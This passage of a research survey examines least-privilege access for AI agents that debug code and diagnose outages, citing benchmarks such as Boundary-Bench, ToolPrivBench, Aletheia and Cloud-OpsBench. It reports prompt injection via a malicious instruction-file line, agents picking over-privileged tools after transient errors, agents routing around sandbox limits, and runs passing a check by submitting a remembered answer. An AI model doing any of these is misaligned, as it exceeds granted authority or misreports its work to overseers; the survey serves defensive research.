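### When there is no single smallest list

Even a perfect prediction of what a task involves may not identify a single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) built tasks from the tables in which Microsoft and Google publish what each permission allows, then looked for the smallest grant that would cover each task. For 29.8% to 33.3% of the tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, several grants were sufficient, none could be made smaller, and each allowed something the others did not. The figure was 3.2% for Google tasks built in a similar way.

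One of the Google examples could easily come up in debugging. An agent that has to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use either of two minimal permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services but lets the agent change data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. A company that fears damage would choose the read-only permission, while one that fears leaks might choose the narrower one. A program that predicts permissions can't make that choice from the task description alone.

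When the necessary operations are known, choosing a reasonable grant seems fairly easy. Xu offered six frontier models a mixture of minimal and larger grants, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. The harder part is probably predicting which operations the task will involve.

### Turning a precise task into exact rules

OAuth is the standard that websites commonly use to let one program act on a user's behalf at another site. It can grant the right to transfer money, but it can't limit that right to a transfer of $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that uses the task to limit a permission to a specific operation like this one.

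In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to check the balance of a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. PAuth handles this as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so that the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program in a restricted language.
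3. Ordinary software extracts a rule from that program. Chase should expect a payment to Citi, equal to a quarter of the balance, and only if the balance exceeds $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a digital signature that binds the figure to its source.
5. Chase checks the signature, divides 1,200 by 4 and accepts a payment of exactly $300 to Citi.

If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user for permission. Only the translation depends on a language model. After that, the same rule always gives the same answer.

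Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. Their benchmark is also called AuthBench but is unrelated to the one by Yan and colleagues. When the tasks stated every detail, PAuth let all 100 run without interrupting the user. It also stopped all 634 adversarial calls and asked the user, who could still approve them. In these calls, the agent changed an amount or a recipient, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition.

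The researchers had rewritten some of the tasks to make them this precise. One originally read "Please check and update my rent payment for the next month", and the refined version adds which transaction to change and the new amount. With the original wording, PAuth still blocked every adversarial call, but only 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. The other 29 omitted a detail or required the agent to look it up elsewhere, such as in a file. PAuth represents such a detail with a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the call always goes to the user.

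An agent can avoid the interruption by looking up the missing detail first, adding it to the task description and having the user confirm the new text. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguous language as a separate problem and assume the task is clear. Surapani and colleagues are less comfortable with that assumption and point out that someone could manipulate a prompt to request a broader rule than the user intended.

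### From a task to an incident ticket

An incident ticket usually describes a symptom. At 14:09, the online shop's ticket could have reported little more than that a third of customers could not place an order. The repair was to restore a connection limit of 200 in address lookup, but the ticket would not have included the service, the setting or the number. PAuth could not have derived an exact rule from it, so it would have referred the repair to the engineer on call. Looking up the missing details first would not help, because finding them is the diagnosis. Once somebody has found the cause, the instruction "Set the connection limit in address lookup back to 200" is precise enough for PAuth to derive a rule.

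A classifier might be better at predicting read access. It could plausibly learn that a ticket about failed orders calls for metrics, logs and traces. If those permissions covered every service in the shop, the prediction would be useful but the access would be broad. If each permission covered one service, the classifier would also have to predict where the fault was, and the ticket's wording might lead it to choose checkout when the fault was elsewhere. The matching program in *CAPMAS* would probably make the same mistake, since it ranks tools by how closely their descriptions resemble the request. The permissions needed for recurring incidents should be easier to predict.

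These are guesses, because there appears to be no published test of these methods on incident tickets. The nearest evidence is probably from the terminal tasks of Yan and colleagues, where the model could inspect the environment before writing the policy. The office tasks also don't show how a classifier would handle a hostile ticket, because Noyan used only legitimate descriptions. Noyan warns that the classifier would grant too many permissions if an attacker tampered with a description. Tickets can include text from customers and error messages, so an attacker may be able to do this without access to the ticketing system.

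Researchers could test a classifier on past incidents by giving it only the text responders had when the alert fired, then checking whether the permissions it listed covered the evidence that later revealed the cause. The labels would be harder to write than for office tasks, because someone would have to decide whether permissions for checks that only ruled out a cause count as needed.

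## Debugging unfamiliar code in a restricted environment

A missing permission can stop an agent either because the task requires it or because the agent chose a method that requires it when another method would not. Only the first case is an argument for broader access. For example, an agent fixing a crash might try to install a debugger system-wide, which requires administrator rights. If it could have unpacked the same debugger in its own folder, the task did not require those rights. A success rate does not distinguish these cases, so someone has to check whether a permitted method existed.

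### Twelve agents under three policies

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, built that check into a benchmark called Boundary-Bench. They took the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of jobs done through a command line, and gave them to 12 pairs of a model and a harness, the software through which a model runs commands. Each pair tried each task three times under each of three policies:

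- Open: the agent runs as root, can write anywhere and can reach any website.
- Non-root: the agent runs as an ordinary user and cannot regain root, but the network and file system stay open.
- Strict: the agent also loses network access except to 205 listed domains, mostly sites that supply code and developer tools, and it can write only to its working folder and a few others.

The operating system enforced these limits. Nobody told the agents about them, so an agent discovered a limit only when a command failed, for instance with a "read-only file system" error. The strict policy put no new limits on reading files, so the results provide little evidence about agents that cannot see part of the code.

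All 12 pairs succeeded less often under the strict policy and cost more to run. Four of them show how much the trade-off varied:

| Model | Success, open | Success, strict | Cost of 89 tasks, open | Cost of 89 tasks, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | $46 | $59 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46 | $123 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | $114 | $138 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13 | $15 |

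Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. With only three trials per task, small differences between models mean little.

To find out what caused the extra cost, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strict policy and read every run. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. In nearly all cases, the agent had abandoned a blocked route and built a workaround, such as compiling its tools from source or finding substitute data. The workarounds worked well on one task, where the success rate stayed at 84%, but on the other, which involved building a machine-learning program called Caffe, the success rate fell from 90% to 29%.

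### What the tasks required

Davidovich and colleagues then replayed the official solution to every task under the strict policy. It still worked for 50 tasks. It failed for another 32, but the researchers could write new solutions that respected the limits. The remaining seven were impossible under the policy because six required writing to a folder that the policy had made read-only, and the seventh required a file from a website that was not on the list.

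The policy therefore ruled out only 8% of the tasks. On the 32 tasks that were still possible but needed a new solution, agents' average success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the cost per task rose to about 2.6 times the original. On the 50 tasks where the official solution still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be due to chance.

Across all 82 solvable tasks, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Agents almost never responded by giving up early. They might waste less time if told the limits at the start, but the benchmark did not test this.

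Of the 2,051 runs under the strict policy with complete records, only a third contain a blocked action, and five tasks accounted for half of all blocked actions. Network restrictions caused most of them. Runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 blocked actions, compared with 1.4 for runs that lacked administrator rights. Package installers retry failed downloads automatically, so some of the network blocks don't reflect persistence by the agent.

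In a few tasks, the benchmark's checks accepted only the usual method. One task asks for a working copy of SQLite, a small database program, and the check looked for it only where an administrator would install it, so every agent scored zero under the strict policy. With a revised check that also accepted a copy in the agent's working folder, 80.6% of runs passed.

### The tasks closest to debugging

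Terminal-Bench covers many kinds of work, much of it building or installing software. Of the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, two look most like debugging.

In one task, the agent must repair a Git repository, which stores a project's code and history. The official solution first saves the user's name in the administrator's home folder, which requires administrator rights, then recovers lost work and merges it. The new solution saves the name in the working folder instead, so it can do the same repair without those rights.

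The other concerns a C++ program that crashes because of how it manages memory. The official solution uses a debugger and changes a system setting for crash records, but the strict policy prevented both. The new solution needs no debugger or network access. It edits one source file so that the standard library sets up some of its data before the program's own memory manager takes over.

It is less clear that the debugger was unnecessary here. The researchers adapted their solution from the official one, so they already knew what was wrong. They showed that somebody can fix the crash without a debugger, but not that an agent could have found its cause without one. Anyone who reviews a finished diagnosis has the same problem, as the shop's engineer did when checking the payment metrics.

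### Removing one permission and trying again

Removing a permission and running the task again is a more direct test of whether the task needs it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for the instruction files that coding agents read to learn how a project works. An attacker can add a line to such a file to request access that the task does not need.

In their main example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and a malicious line tells it to upload an archive to another machine first. Aletheia handles this in five steps:

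1. A language model translates the line into three permissions: to read the archive, to run the file-copying program and to connect to the other machine.
2. The agent does the task with all three permissions, and a set of tests checks the renamed function.
3. Aletheia restores the original project, removes one permission and has the agent repeat the task with the same instructions.
4. If the function passes the tests both times, Aletheia classes the removed permission as unnecessary for this task.
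5. It tests the other two permissions in the same way, always starting from the full set.

It also checks that each removal reduced the agent's access, because taking away permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read its whole folder.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at about $0.22 per file. However, every run used the same model and the same renaming task, and renaming a function is far easier than finding an unknown fault.

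The method can show that a permission is unnecessary but not that it is necessary, since the agent may fail the second time for an unrelated reason. It may also be unsafe to remove all the permissions that Aletheia classes as unnecessary together. For example, an agent with two editing tools can do without either one but may still need one of them.

Chance matters more in debugging, where an agent with full access often fails anyway. The Caffe task illustrates this, although the strict policy removed many permissions at once. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 90% of open runs and 29% of strict ones, so if it ran once under each policy, both runs would succeed about 26% of the time (0.90 × 0.29). In those cases, Aletheia's rule would class the missing access as unnecessary, even though removing it raised the failure rate from 10% to 71%.

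Repeating each run many times with and without a permission, and comparing the success rates, would better show whether the permission is useful. Permissions that an investigator uses only to rule out a cause would also count as useful if agents found the fault less often without them. The comparison is possible only when a team can recreate the fault at will.

### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

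The 544 scenarios mentioned earlier, in which agents often used more power than they needed, come from ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each scenario gives an agent six tools, any of which could complete the task. Three have ordinary permissions and three have more than the task needs. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a server being briefly unavailable, but a second call succeeds. The researchers call a choice over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

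Six models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, including Qwen3-8B, a small model, at 64.9%. The rate was below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one scenario, a user wanted to raise a limit on requests to an inventory service in a test environment. A small Qwen model chose an administrator's tool that skips the usual checks, without first trying any of the three tools restricted to that environment.

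Temporary errors often led agents to choose a stronger tool. GPT-5.2 did so at once in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one failure and in 35 after two. Commands often fail during debugging, so a debugging agent will frequently be in this situation. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates of stronger-tool use, and Yang and colleagues suggest that troubleshooting makes powerful operations look legitimate.

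One simple remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added a label to every tool in the benchmark, which reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 points. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the problem, as the agent tried each ordinary tool once and then used a stronger one. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer low privilege usually worked better. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without using any of the stronger tools, up from 18.8%.

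Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios when it had neither labels nor the instruction. This is safe, but during an outage an engineer would have to step in when a second attempt would have been enough.

Developers can also train models to use less authority. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on similar scenarios and reduced its rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%, with almost no change in its scores on general tests. Ordinary safety training taught two other models to refuse harmful requests but did not have the same effect on over-privileged choices, which one of them made more often than before.

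In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) gave a small model 1,500 tasks that involved running real commands and calling other services, and penalised any authority beyond what each task required. They measured six kinds of authority, including changing data, reading secrets and causing effects that outlast the task. On tasks held back from training, the share completed properly and without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. The share of runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%.

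The training transferred poorly to ToolPrivBench, where the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 45.2% to 45.0%. The rate fell to 38.1% after another 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark. Poor transfer is a concern for debugging, where much of the work is unfamiliar. The training also requires someone to state in advance how much authority each task needs, which is possible for an invented task but not for an undiagnosed fault. Tu and Tu recommend such training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes, not as a replacement.

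### Broad power in a disposable copy

Developers can give an agent broad power over a copy of the code and very little over anything else. The agent receives the source code inside a container, where it can install programs, change any file and crash the software repeatedly. The developer then reviews the proposed fix and deletes the container. Least privilege applies at the container's boundary. The agent needs no production passwords or customer records, and access to a short list of websites is enough.

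Boundary-Bench lends this arrangement some support. On the solvable tasks, losing root access alone reduced average success from 72.5% to 66.9%, and the additional file and network limits together reduced it by only another 1.8 points. Root access carries little risk in a well-isolated container, so a company could allow it there and restrict the network instead, though the benchmark did not test that combination.

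The agent's first job in the copy is usually to reproduce the bug on demand. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) counts a reproduction as successful only if a test fails on the faulty version in the way the bug report describes and passes on the repaired version. The test must also run the actual faulty code, not a simulated replacement.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReProAgent*, describe an agent that writes such tests. One of their examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A user reported that a message with an empty list of tags came back with a missing value when Django saved and reloaded it, which caused an error on a web page. The agent's work on such a report has four stages:

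1. It searches the project for the code involved, here the functions that save and reload messages.
2. It follows the data through that code to see how the failure arises. Django checks whether the tags are empty when it should check whether they are missing.
3. It looks at the project's existing tests to learn how to set up a new one.
4. It writes a test that creates a message with empty tags, saves and reloads it, and checks that the tags are still empty. It then runs the test in the container, compares the failure with the report and revises the test if they don't match.

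Every stage needs only the copy. This bug report was unusually helpful because the user had already explained the faulty check and supplied commands that triggered it.

A new bug has no repaired version to run the test on. *Echo* (Fei, Pan and Sarro, 2026) therefore has its agent write a possible fix too, then checks that the test fails without the fix and passes with it. This is weaker evidence than testing against a real repair, because an agent that has misunderstood the bug could write a wrong test and a wrong fix that together pass the check.

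ReProAgent reproduced 58.43% of the issues in one benchmark and 70.30% in another, at an average cost of $0.14 per issue. It used GPT-5-mini, a small model, so newer models can probably reproduce more. Both benchmarks contain only issues that developers eventually fixed, which may exclude many of the bugs that are hardest to reproduce.

### Faults that a copy misses

The online shop's outage would have been hard to reproduce from the source code alone, because the faulty connection limit was in the production configuration. Even a copy with the wrong limit would have worked under light use. If each address lookup occupies a connection for a tenth of a second, twenty connections can handle 200 lookups a second. When 300 lookups arrive every second, a third of them have to wait or fail. A test that places one order at a time uses one connection and passes. To see the fault, the agent would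 have to copy the configuration and send more than 200 lookups a second, which it would probably do only if it already suspected the limit.

Other faults depend on data that has built up over time. The slow App Engine application that Google's engineers investigated checked thousands of access-control entries on every request. With a fresh database, the same code would have run quickly. A team could copy the real data as well, but the copy would expose private records and need its own protection.

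Timing is harder to copy. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) recommends reproducing bugs in a container because it shuts out noise such as interrupts and other activity on the machine. Isolation makes most tests more reliable, but it can remove the conditions that trigger a race, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order.

Outside services cause similar problems. The Boundary-Bench task that needed a file from a blocked website was impossible whatever permissions the agent had in its own environment. Agents still passed in 13 runs by submitting the expected number, possibly from memory, so passing the test did not prove they had done the work. A developer can simulate an outside service, but the simulation will reproduce the service's faults only if someone knows to include them.

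An agent working from a copy may also not know what else is happening in production. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that Meta engineers who reviewed an agent's fixes for failing tests complained that some made sense in isolation but ignored features the company was gradually releasing.

The most direct evidence on these limits is in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026). Pinto followed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through eight database incidents in ten days on a system that sends marketing messages. The agent had the full code, a local database and the tests, but only partial access to production. It could search some logs and write database queries for a person to run.

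The agent needed no further access for the three incidents that did not depend on several operations running at once. The other five did, and all five began with a wrong diagnosis. In one, part of the system held a lock on a database row that its own next step needed. The agent first tried releasing the lock earlier, but production logs showed 12 more failures in six minutes, and only the third change worked. In another, measurements ruled out six successive explanations for slow sending before the team fixed it by changing a setting.

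Pinto attributes one of the five wrong starts to missing access alone and the other four to both missing access and faulty reasoning. He worked at the company and directed the agent himself, and he could not rerun the incidents with broader access. An open-weights model from DeepSeek handled about 79% of the model calls, so a stronger model might have made fewer mistakes.

Much of what the agent lacked was evidence from production, such as complete reports of deadlocks, in which operations block one another, and a live view of the database's locks. A person could run a query for the agent, but sometimes the lock was gone by the time the result arrived. More access inside the copy would not have helped here, but permission to read a few specific records in production might have.

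## Diagnosing outages from logs, metrics and traces

Pinto's agent needed evidence from production but may not have needed access to the production machines. A running system can send its metrics, logs and traces elsewhere, and an agent can query those records without accessing the system that produced them. One reply to the five-step argument is therefore that an administrator could approve a few kinds of read-only query in advance and let the agent decide how to investigate with them.

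### Querying a store instead of logging in

If the shop kept no central records, an engineer investigating why address lookup was slow would have to log in to the machine it runs on, read its files and list its running processes. Such a login usually allows much more than reading. Depending on the account, the engineer may also be able to restart the service, edit its configuration or copy the passwords stored beside it.

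With a central store, the agent needs no login to that machine:

1. Each service sends its telemetry to a database that the company runs separately.
2. An administrator gives the agent a credential that can read this database and do nothing else.
3. The agent sends a query, such as a request for one service's error rate over the past half hour, and the database returns the matching records.

A badly chosen query to the telemetry store may waste time, but it can't restart a service or change a setting. The store can also keep records from machines that no longer exist.

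Four kinds of query would have been enough to diagnose the shop's outage:

| Kind of query | What the agent fills in | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | All services, 13:45 to 14:15 | Checkout is failing, and pricing and tax have been slow since 14:05 |
| Logs | Checkout, then pricing | Each timed out while waiting for the next service |
| Traces | One failed order | Nearly all the delay is in the call from tax to address lookup |
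| Recent changes | Address lookup, since 13:00 | Someone cut the connection limit from 200 to 20 at 14:02 |

An administrator could have approved all four the day before, because the agent fills in the name of the faulty service later. But this also means the approval has to cover all 40 services.

The last query is for configuration history, which is usually stored separately from telemetry. An agent that could read only metrics, logs and traces would have found the slow call but not the edit that caused it.

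### Read-only triage at Amazon

One team at Amazon already works roughly like this. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The team runs the servers that pass users' requests to language models. The agent runs on Kiro, so this is Amazon's account of its own product.

When an alarm opens a ticket, a program starts a separate agent session to investigate it. The agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts ("dozens", according to Somarouthu) and connects to logs, tickets, release pipelines, code reviews and Slack messages. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the team can put the rest behind extra checks.

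At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had established that customers were affected, ruled out several explanations and recommended a next step, with each claim linked to the query behind it. The on-call engineer only had to read this and decide what to do. The diagnosis left two possible causes, a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity, so it was useful triage but did not settle the root cause.

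In another case a week earlier, an alarm made a new model look short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the record of where its request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two serving cells, which are isolated groups of servers. It suspected that the cells had uneven quotas and used its read-only credentials to check. The check exposed a bug in a system that Kiro depends on. Nobody seems to have foreseen this fault, but the agent could trace it with the access that the team had set in advance.

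The team also gives the agent 107 playbooks, each with instructions for one situation. The agent sees only an index until a ticket matches a playbook, because loading them all would fill its context window. It can also search hundreds of past investigations. After a new kind of incident, the agent drafts a new playbook or an addition to an existing one, and engineers review it. On the night of the incident, the agent drafted and engineers reviewed an addition to the rate-limit playbook, a step for checking individual cells.

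The agent can use the playbooks to decide where to look, but it can reach only what the accounts allow. Engineers have corrected the agent hundreds of times over thousands of runs, so it does make mistakes, but two successes chosen by the team aren't enough to estimate how often.

### Twelve tools for 57 types of fault

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how agents perform with a fixed set of queries. Wang, Yu and colleagues introduced faults into two demonstration applications on a real Kubernetes cluster, a shop with 11 services (OnlineBoutique) and a booking system with 41 (TrainTicket). The benchmark has 754 cases and 57 types of fault, including exhausted quotas, wrong port numbers, overloaded databases and bugs in the code.

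After confirming that a fault had visible effects, the researchers ran twelve diagnostic tools on every valid target and saved the responses. An agent taking the test reads a short description of the symptoms, chooses a tool and a target, and receives the saved response, so every model investigates exactly the same incident. The tools cover alerts, logs, service dependencies, Kubernetes state, configuration and source code. OnlineBoutique cases have an average of 599 saved responses each, and TrainTicket cases have 1,708.

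An agent must name both the faulty component and the type of fault to score a point. The best of eleven models did so in 78% of cases on OnlineBoutique and 68% on TrainTicket, and the averages were 59% and 49%. Agents could therefore use twelve kinds of query to diagnose a wide range of faults they could not have anticipated.

The benchmark can't show how often such a set would be enough in practice, because the researchers kept only cases where the tools could reveal all the evidence needed. They also introduced only one fault at a time.

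Accuracy varies widely between faults, which the averages don't show. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 was right in 88% of the easy cases and 89% of the medium ones, but in none of the hard ones. No model exceeded 29% on the hard cases, in which a machine or the network slows down while every service still appears healthy. The agent has to work out which of many slow services is the source.

### Right answers without the evidence

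Cloud-OpsBench also records whether an agent found the evidence for its answer. Each case lists the facts an investigator should establish, three on average, and the researchers accept several ways of establishing each one. GPT-5 named the right cause without finding all the evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases. It was right in 68% of cases on each system, so nearly half of its correct diagnoses were missing some of the evidence.

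The researchers read 100 such investigations from three models. In 73% of them, the agent stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to its source. In another 22%, it guessed from evidence that fitted more than one cause. In the remaining 5%, it reached the answer by a sound route that the researchers had not listed.

An incomplete investigation can identify the right fault but miss its details. In one TrainTicket case, the login service was trying to reach its database on port 34001. The agent saw that connections failed and correctly reported that the port was wrong, but it never looked up the right one, 3306, which anyone repairing the fault would need. In an OnlineBoutique case, the product catalogue's response times at the slow end rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly blamed a delay in the code but never opened the code, so it missed the deliberate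 three-second pause there.

The agent in the catalogue case found the answer without reading source code, but it would need permission to read the code to confirm its guess before anyone made a change. An administrator who saw only that the agent had succeeded might conclude that the permission was unnecessary. Aletheia's method, which removes a permission and checks whether the result still passes, would lead to the same conclusion.

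On other benchmarks too, agents sometimes give correct answers without the evidence to support them. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenRCA 2.0, in which 76.0% of agents named a correct service and 61.5% followed a verified path from cause to symptom. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data systems, reports that some agents reach the right answer by luck, and notes that other researchers found the same in coding agents.

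Agents can often collect more evidence without any additional access. Wang, Yu and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, in five ways, each with the same twelve tools and a limit of 50 tool calls. Two used Codex and OpenCode, which are harnesses built for coding. The other three used simpler designs in which the model works step by step, plans ahead or reviews its own answer.

| Way of running GLM-5.1 | OnlineBoutique: correct | OnlineBoutique: full evidence | TrainTicket: correct | TrainTicket: full evidence |
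|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 81% | 68% | 55% | 38% |
| Planning ahead | 76% | 64% | 62% | 50% |
| Reviewing its answer | 84% | 68% | 57% | 36% |
| OpenCode | 84% | 81% | 63% | 71% |
| Codex | 86% | 83% | 67% | 81% |

On TrainTicket, Codex collected the full evidence more than twice as often as the step-by-step design. It made 17 tool calls per case, compared with 10 for the step-by-step design, and processed about 60% more text. A company whose agent returns poorly supported diagnoses could therefore try a better harness before giving the agent more permissions.

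Examples of successful investigations with similar symptoms helped less reliably. With them, the average accuracy of three other models rose from 70% to 79% on OnlineBoutique but fell from 58% to 56% on TrainTicket. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so an example may lead the agent to skip the check that would find the actual cause. A library of playbooks like Kiro's could have the same problem, though engineers review its entries.

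### Missing evidence and faulty reasoning

A failed diagnosis is a reason to give an agent broader access only if the agent could not reach the evidence it needed. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) separates missing evidence from mistakes in reasoning. Ordinary software first searches the metrics, traces and logs for anomalies and summarises each one. A language model then investigates the summaries with seven predefined read-only tools. The model can't write code or search the raw telemetry freely.

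EviRCA was tested on OpenRCA, a set of 335 cases from three systems. Depending on the query, an agent must give the fault's time, component, reason, or some combination of these, and a single error makes the whole answer wrong. EviRCA solved 40.6% of cases with one model and 43.9% with another. An agent that wrote its own code to search the raw data solved at most 13.4%.

Another method gave the model data only from metrics that engineers had picked as useful. It solved at most 15.2% of problems, which suggests that knowing which metrics to check is only a small part of the task.

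The faulty component was missing from the summaries in 22.5% of EviRCA's failures on single-fault cases. In most of the other failures, the model had the evidence but misjudged it. The most common mistake, in 35% of failures, was to blame a component further along the chain because its symptoms were stronger. At the shop, this would mean blaming checkout because the errors appeared there.

Missing evidence mattered much more for some faults. In one of the three systems, the summaries omitted the faulty component in 89.6% of the failed network cases. The software that wrote the summaries may have overlooked signs of those faults in the raw telemetry, but an agent confined to these tools could not check.

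Lu and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about free exploration. They compared nine agent designs, all using the same Qwen model, on 500 faults in TrainTicket. The three best designs could write any query against a shared telemetry store and change direction as they learned more. These designs found the faulty service in 77.6% to 79.6% of cases. The other six were more constrained, for example by following a fixed plan or testing only a few theories, and found it in 42.6% to 65.2%.

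The code-writing agent that EviRCA beat also did poorly in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, who found that it settled on an answer as soon as it could produce one. EviRCA's result therefore does not show that fixed tools beat a good agent with free queries, which makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Neither study gave an agent access to live machines. The best agents in the larger comparison could run any query on the telemetry store, which is much narrower access than being able to open anything in the company.

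This somewhat weakens the original claim. If the best agents need to write their own queries, an administrator can decide in advance which data they can search, but not exactly which queries they will run. The Azure team had a similar experience when it replaced its specialised tools with general ones.

Lu and colleagues also examined 154 failed runs of one of the best agents and found three types of failure: the agent never looked at evidence it could have reached, misread evidence it had, or reasoned without regard to the evidence. More permissions would not have prevented these mistakes. The agent never checked a specific component's resources, such as memory, in 63.5% of the failed runs with Qwen and 34.0% of those with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet more often misread what it found, and in 86.0% of its failures it misunderstood what a measurement meant, for instance by confusing the service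 that made a call with the one that received it.

The researchers then gave agents a profile of the available data, a list of common errors to avoid and a final check of their reasoning. This raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 tested combinations of agent, model and benchmark. One agent had blamed an advertising service that was always noisy, but with these additions it went on to examine the storage machines and found the faulty disk.

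More data can make a diagnosis worse. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (*Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, 2026) ran 48,000 simulated scenarios with six open-weight models, withholding one type of telemetry at a time. Without metrics, most models became 7 to 15 percentage points worse at locating faults. Without logs, they became up to 13 points worse at identifying the type of fault. But without traces, they often did better. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and models focused on them and neglected other clues.

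Agents sometimes do need traces. In one of the systems used to test EviRCA, removing traces reduced the share of solved cases by 45.1 percentage points, because a failing machine often showed up only as slow calls to the programs running on it. EviRCA condenses its traces before the model sees them, which may explain why they helped. The models in Riddell and colleagues' study were also fairly weak, and the best one rarely identified both the location and the type of fault correctly on the harder dataset.

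Stronger models should reduce reasoning errors. When Lu and colleagues replaced Qwen with Sonnet in the same agent, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 90.0%. With Sonnet, the agent did almost as well when the fault was far from the symptom as when it was close. Models newer than Sonnet 4.6 may do better still, but they can't recover evidence nobody recorded.

### With only the incident report

*CloudIR-Bench* tests how well models predict the root cause of an incident without telemetry. Each model received the title of a real incident and a short summary of its symptoms and impact, after the researchers had removed anything that gave away the cause. The researchers checked 375 predicted root causes by hand, from three models and 125 incidents.

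They judged 26.4% of the predictions correct, but only 7 of the 375 were precise. Most of the other correct answers were vague, and a few contained factual errors. The models declined to name a cause in 16 cases, so an engineer would have received a confident wrong answer far more often than been told that the report didn't contain enough information.

In one incident, customers of Google's cloud and office services could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that distributes traffic among servers. The model's suggested cause was a problem with "the backend service, API, or database" that handles uploads. This covers nearly every system involved in an upload but omits the load balancer.

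This result also matters for predicting an agent's permissions from a ticket. A program that used the model's answer to decide what the agent could read would have granted access to the upload system but not to the configuration that revealed the fault.

The three models, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, are old, and current ones would probably guess better. The incidents also differ from those in the telemetry benchmarks, so the scores don't measure exactly how much telemetry helps. But many different faults can cause the same failed upload, and no model can determine which one occurred from a description that fits them all.

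### Faults that nobody planned to record

Telemetry contains only what somebody arranged to record. Suppose address lookup had not reported how many connections it was using, and the engineer had edited the file directly on the machine, leaving no entry in the change history. The trace would still have led the agent to address lookup, but nothing in the store would have explained the delay. The investigation could then continue in several ways:

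- Someone could add a log message or a new metric. This means changing the program, releasing it to production and waiting for the fault to happen again.
- Someone could attach a debugger to the running service. A debugger can pause the program and read what is in its memory, which may include customers' details.
- Someone could run a live test, for example by opening 21 connections at once to see whether the last one has to wait. This adds load to a service that is already struggling.

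Each of these requires more than read access to the store. Google's engineers ran into this limit with the slow App Engine application, whose developers had to add their own measurements to find the cause.

The delay in the product catalogue is an easier case. Telemetry showed that the service was slow, and the explanation was in its source code, which an agent can read without affecting production. A company can therefore cover more faults by adding source code and configuration to the fixed set of queries, as Cloud-OpsBench does. This won't help with a fault that depends on a program's momentary state, such as the database locks that disappeared before Pinto's agent could see them.

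Missing records can also mislead an agent, because a component that has failed completely may stop sending telemetry. Lu and colleagues found that agents treated silence or missing data as a sign of health in 44.2% of the failed runs with Qwen and 30.0% of those with Sonnet. An agent with a fixed set of queries therefore needs a way to tell a healthy service from one that has stopped reporting, such as checking when the last record arrived.

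Some tools that appear only to read data also act on the live system. One of the twelve tools in Cloud-OpsBench tests whether a service accepts connections on a given port. An agent that tries the wrong port sees the connection fail and may mistake this for part of the outage. In the benchmark, the tool reads its response from a file, but in production it would contact the service.

### Is company-wide read access narrow?

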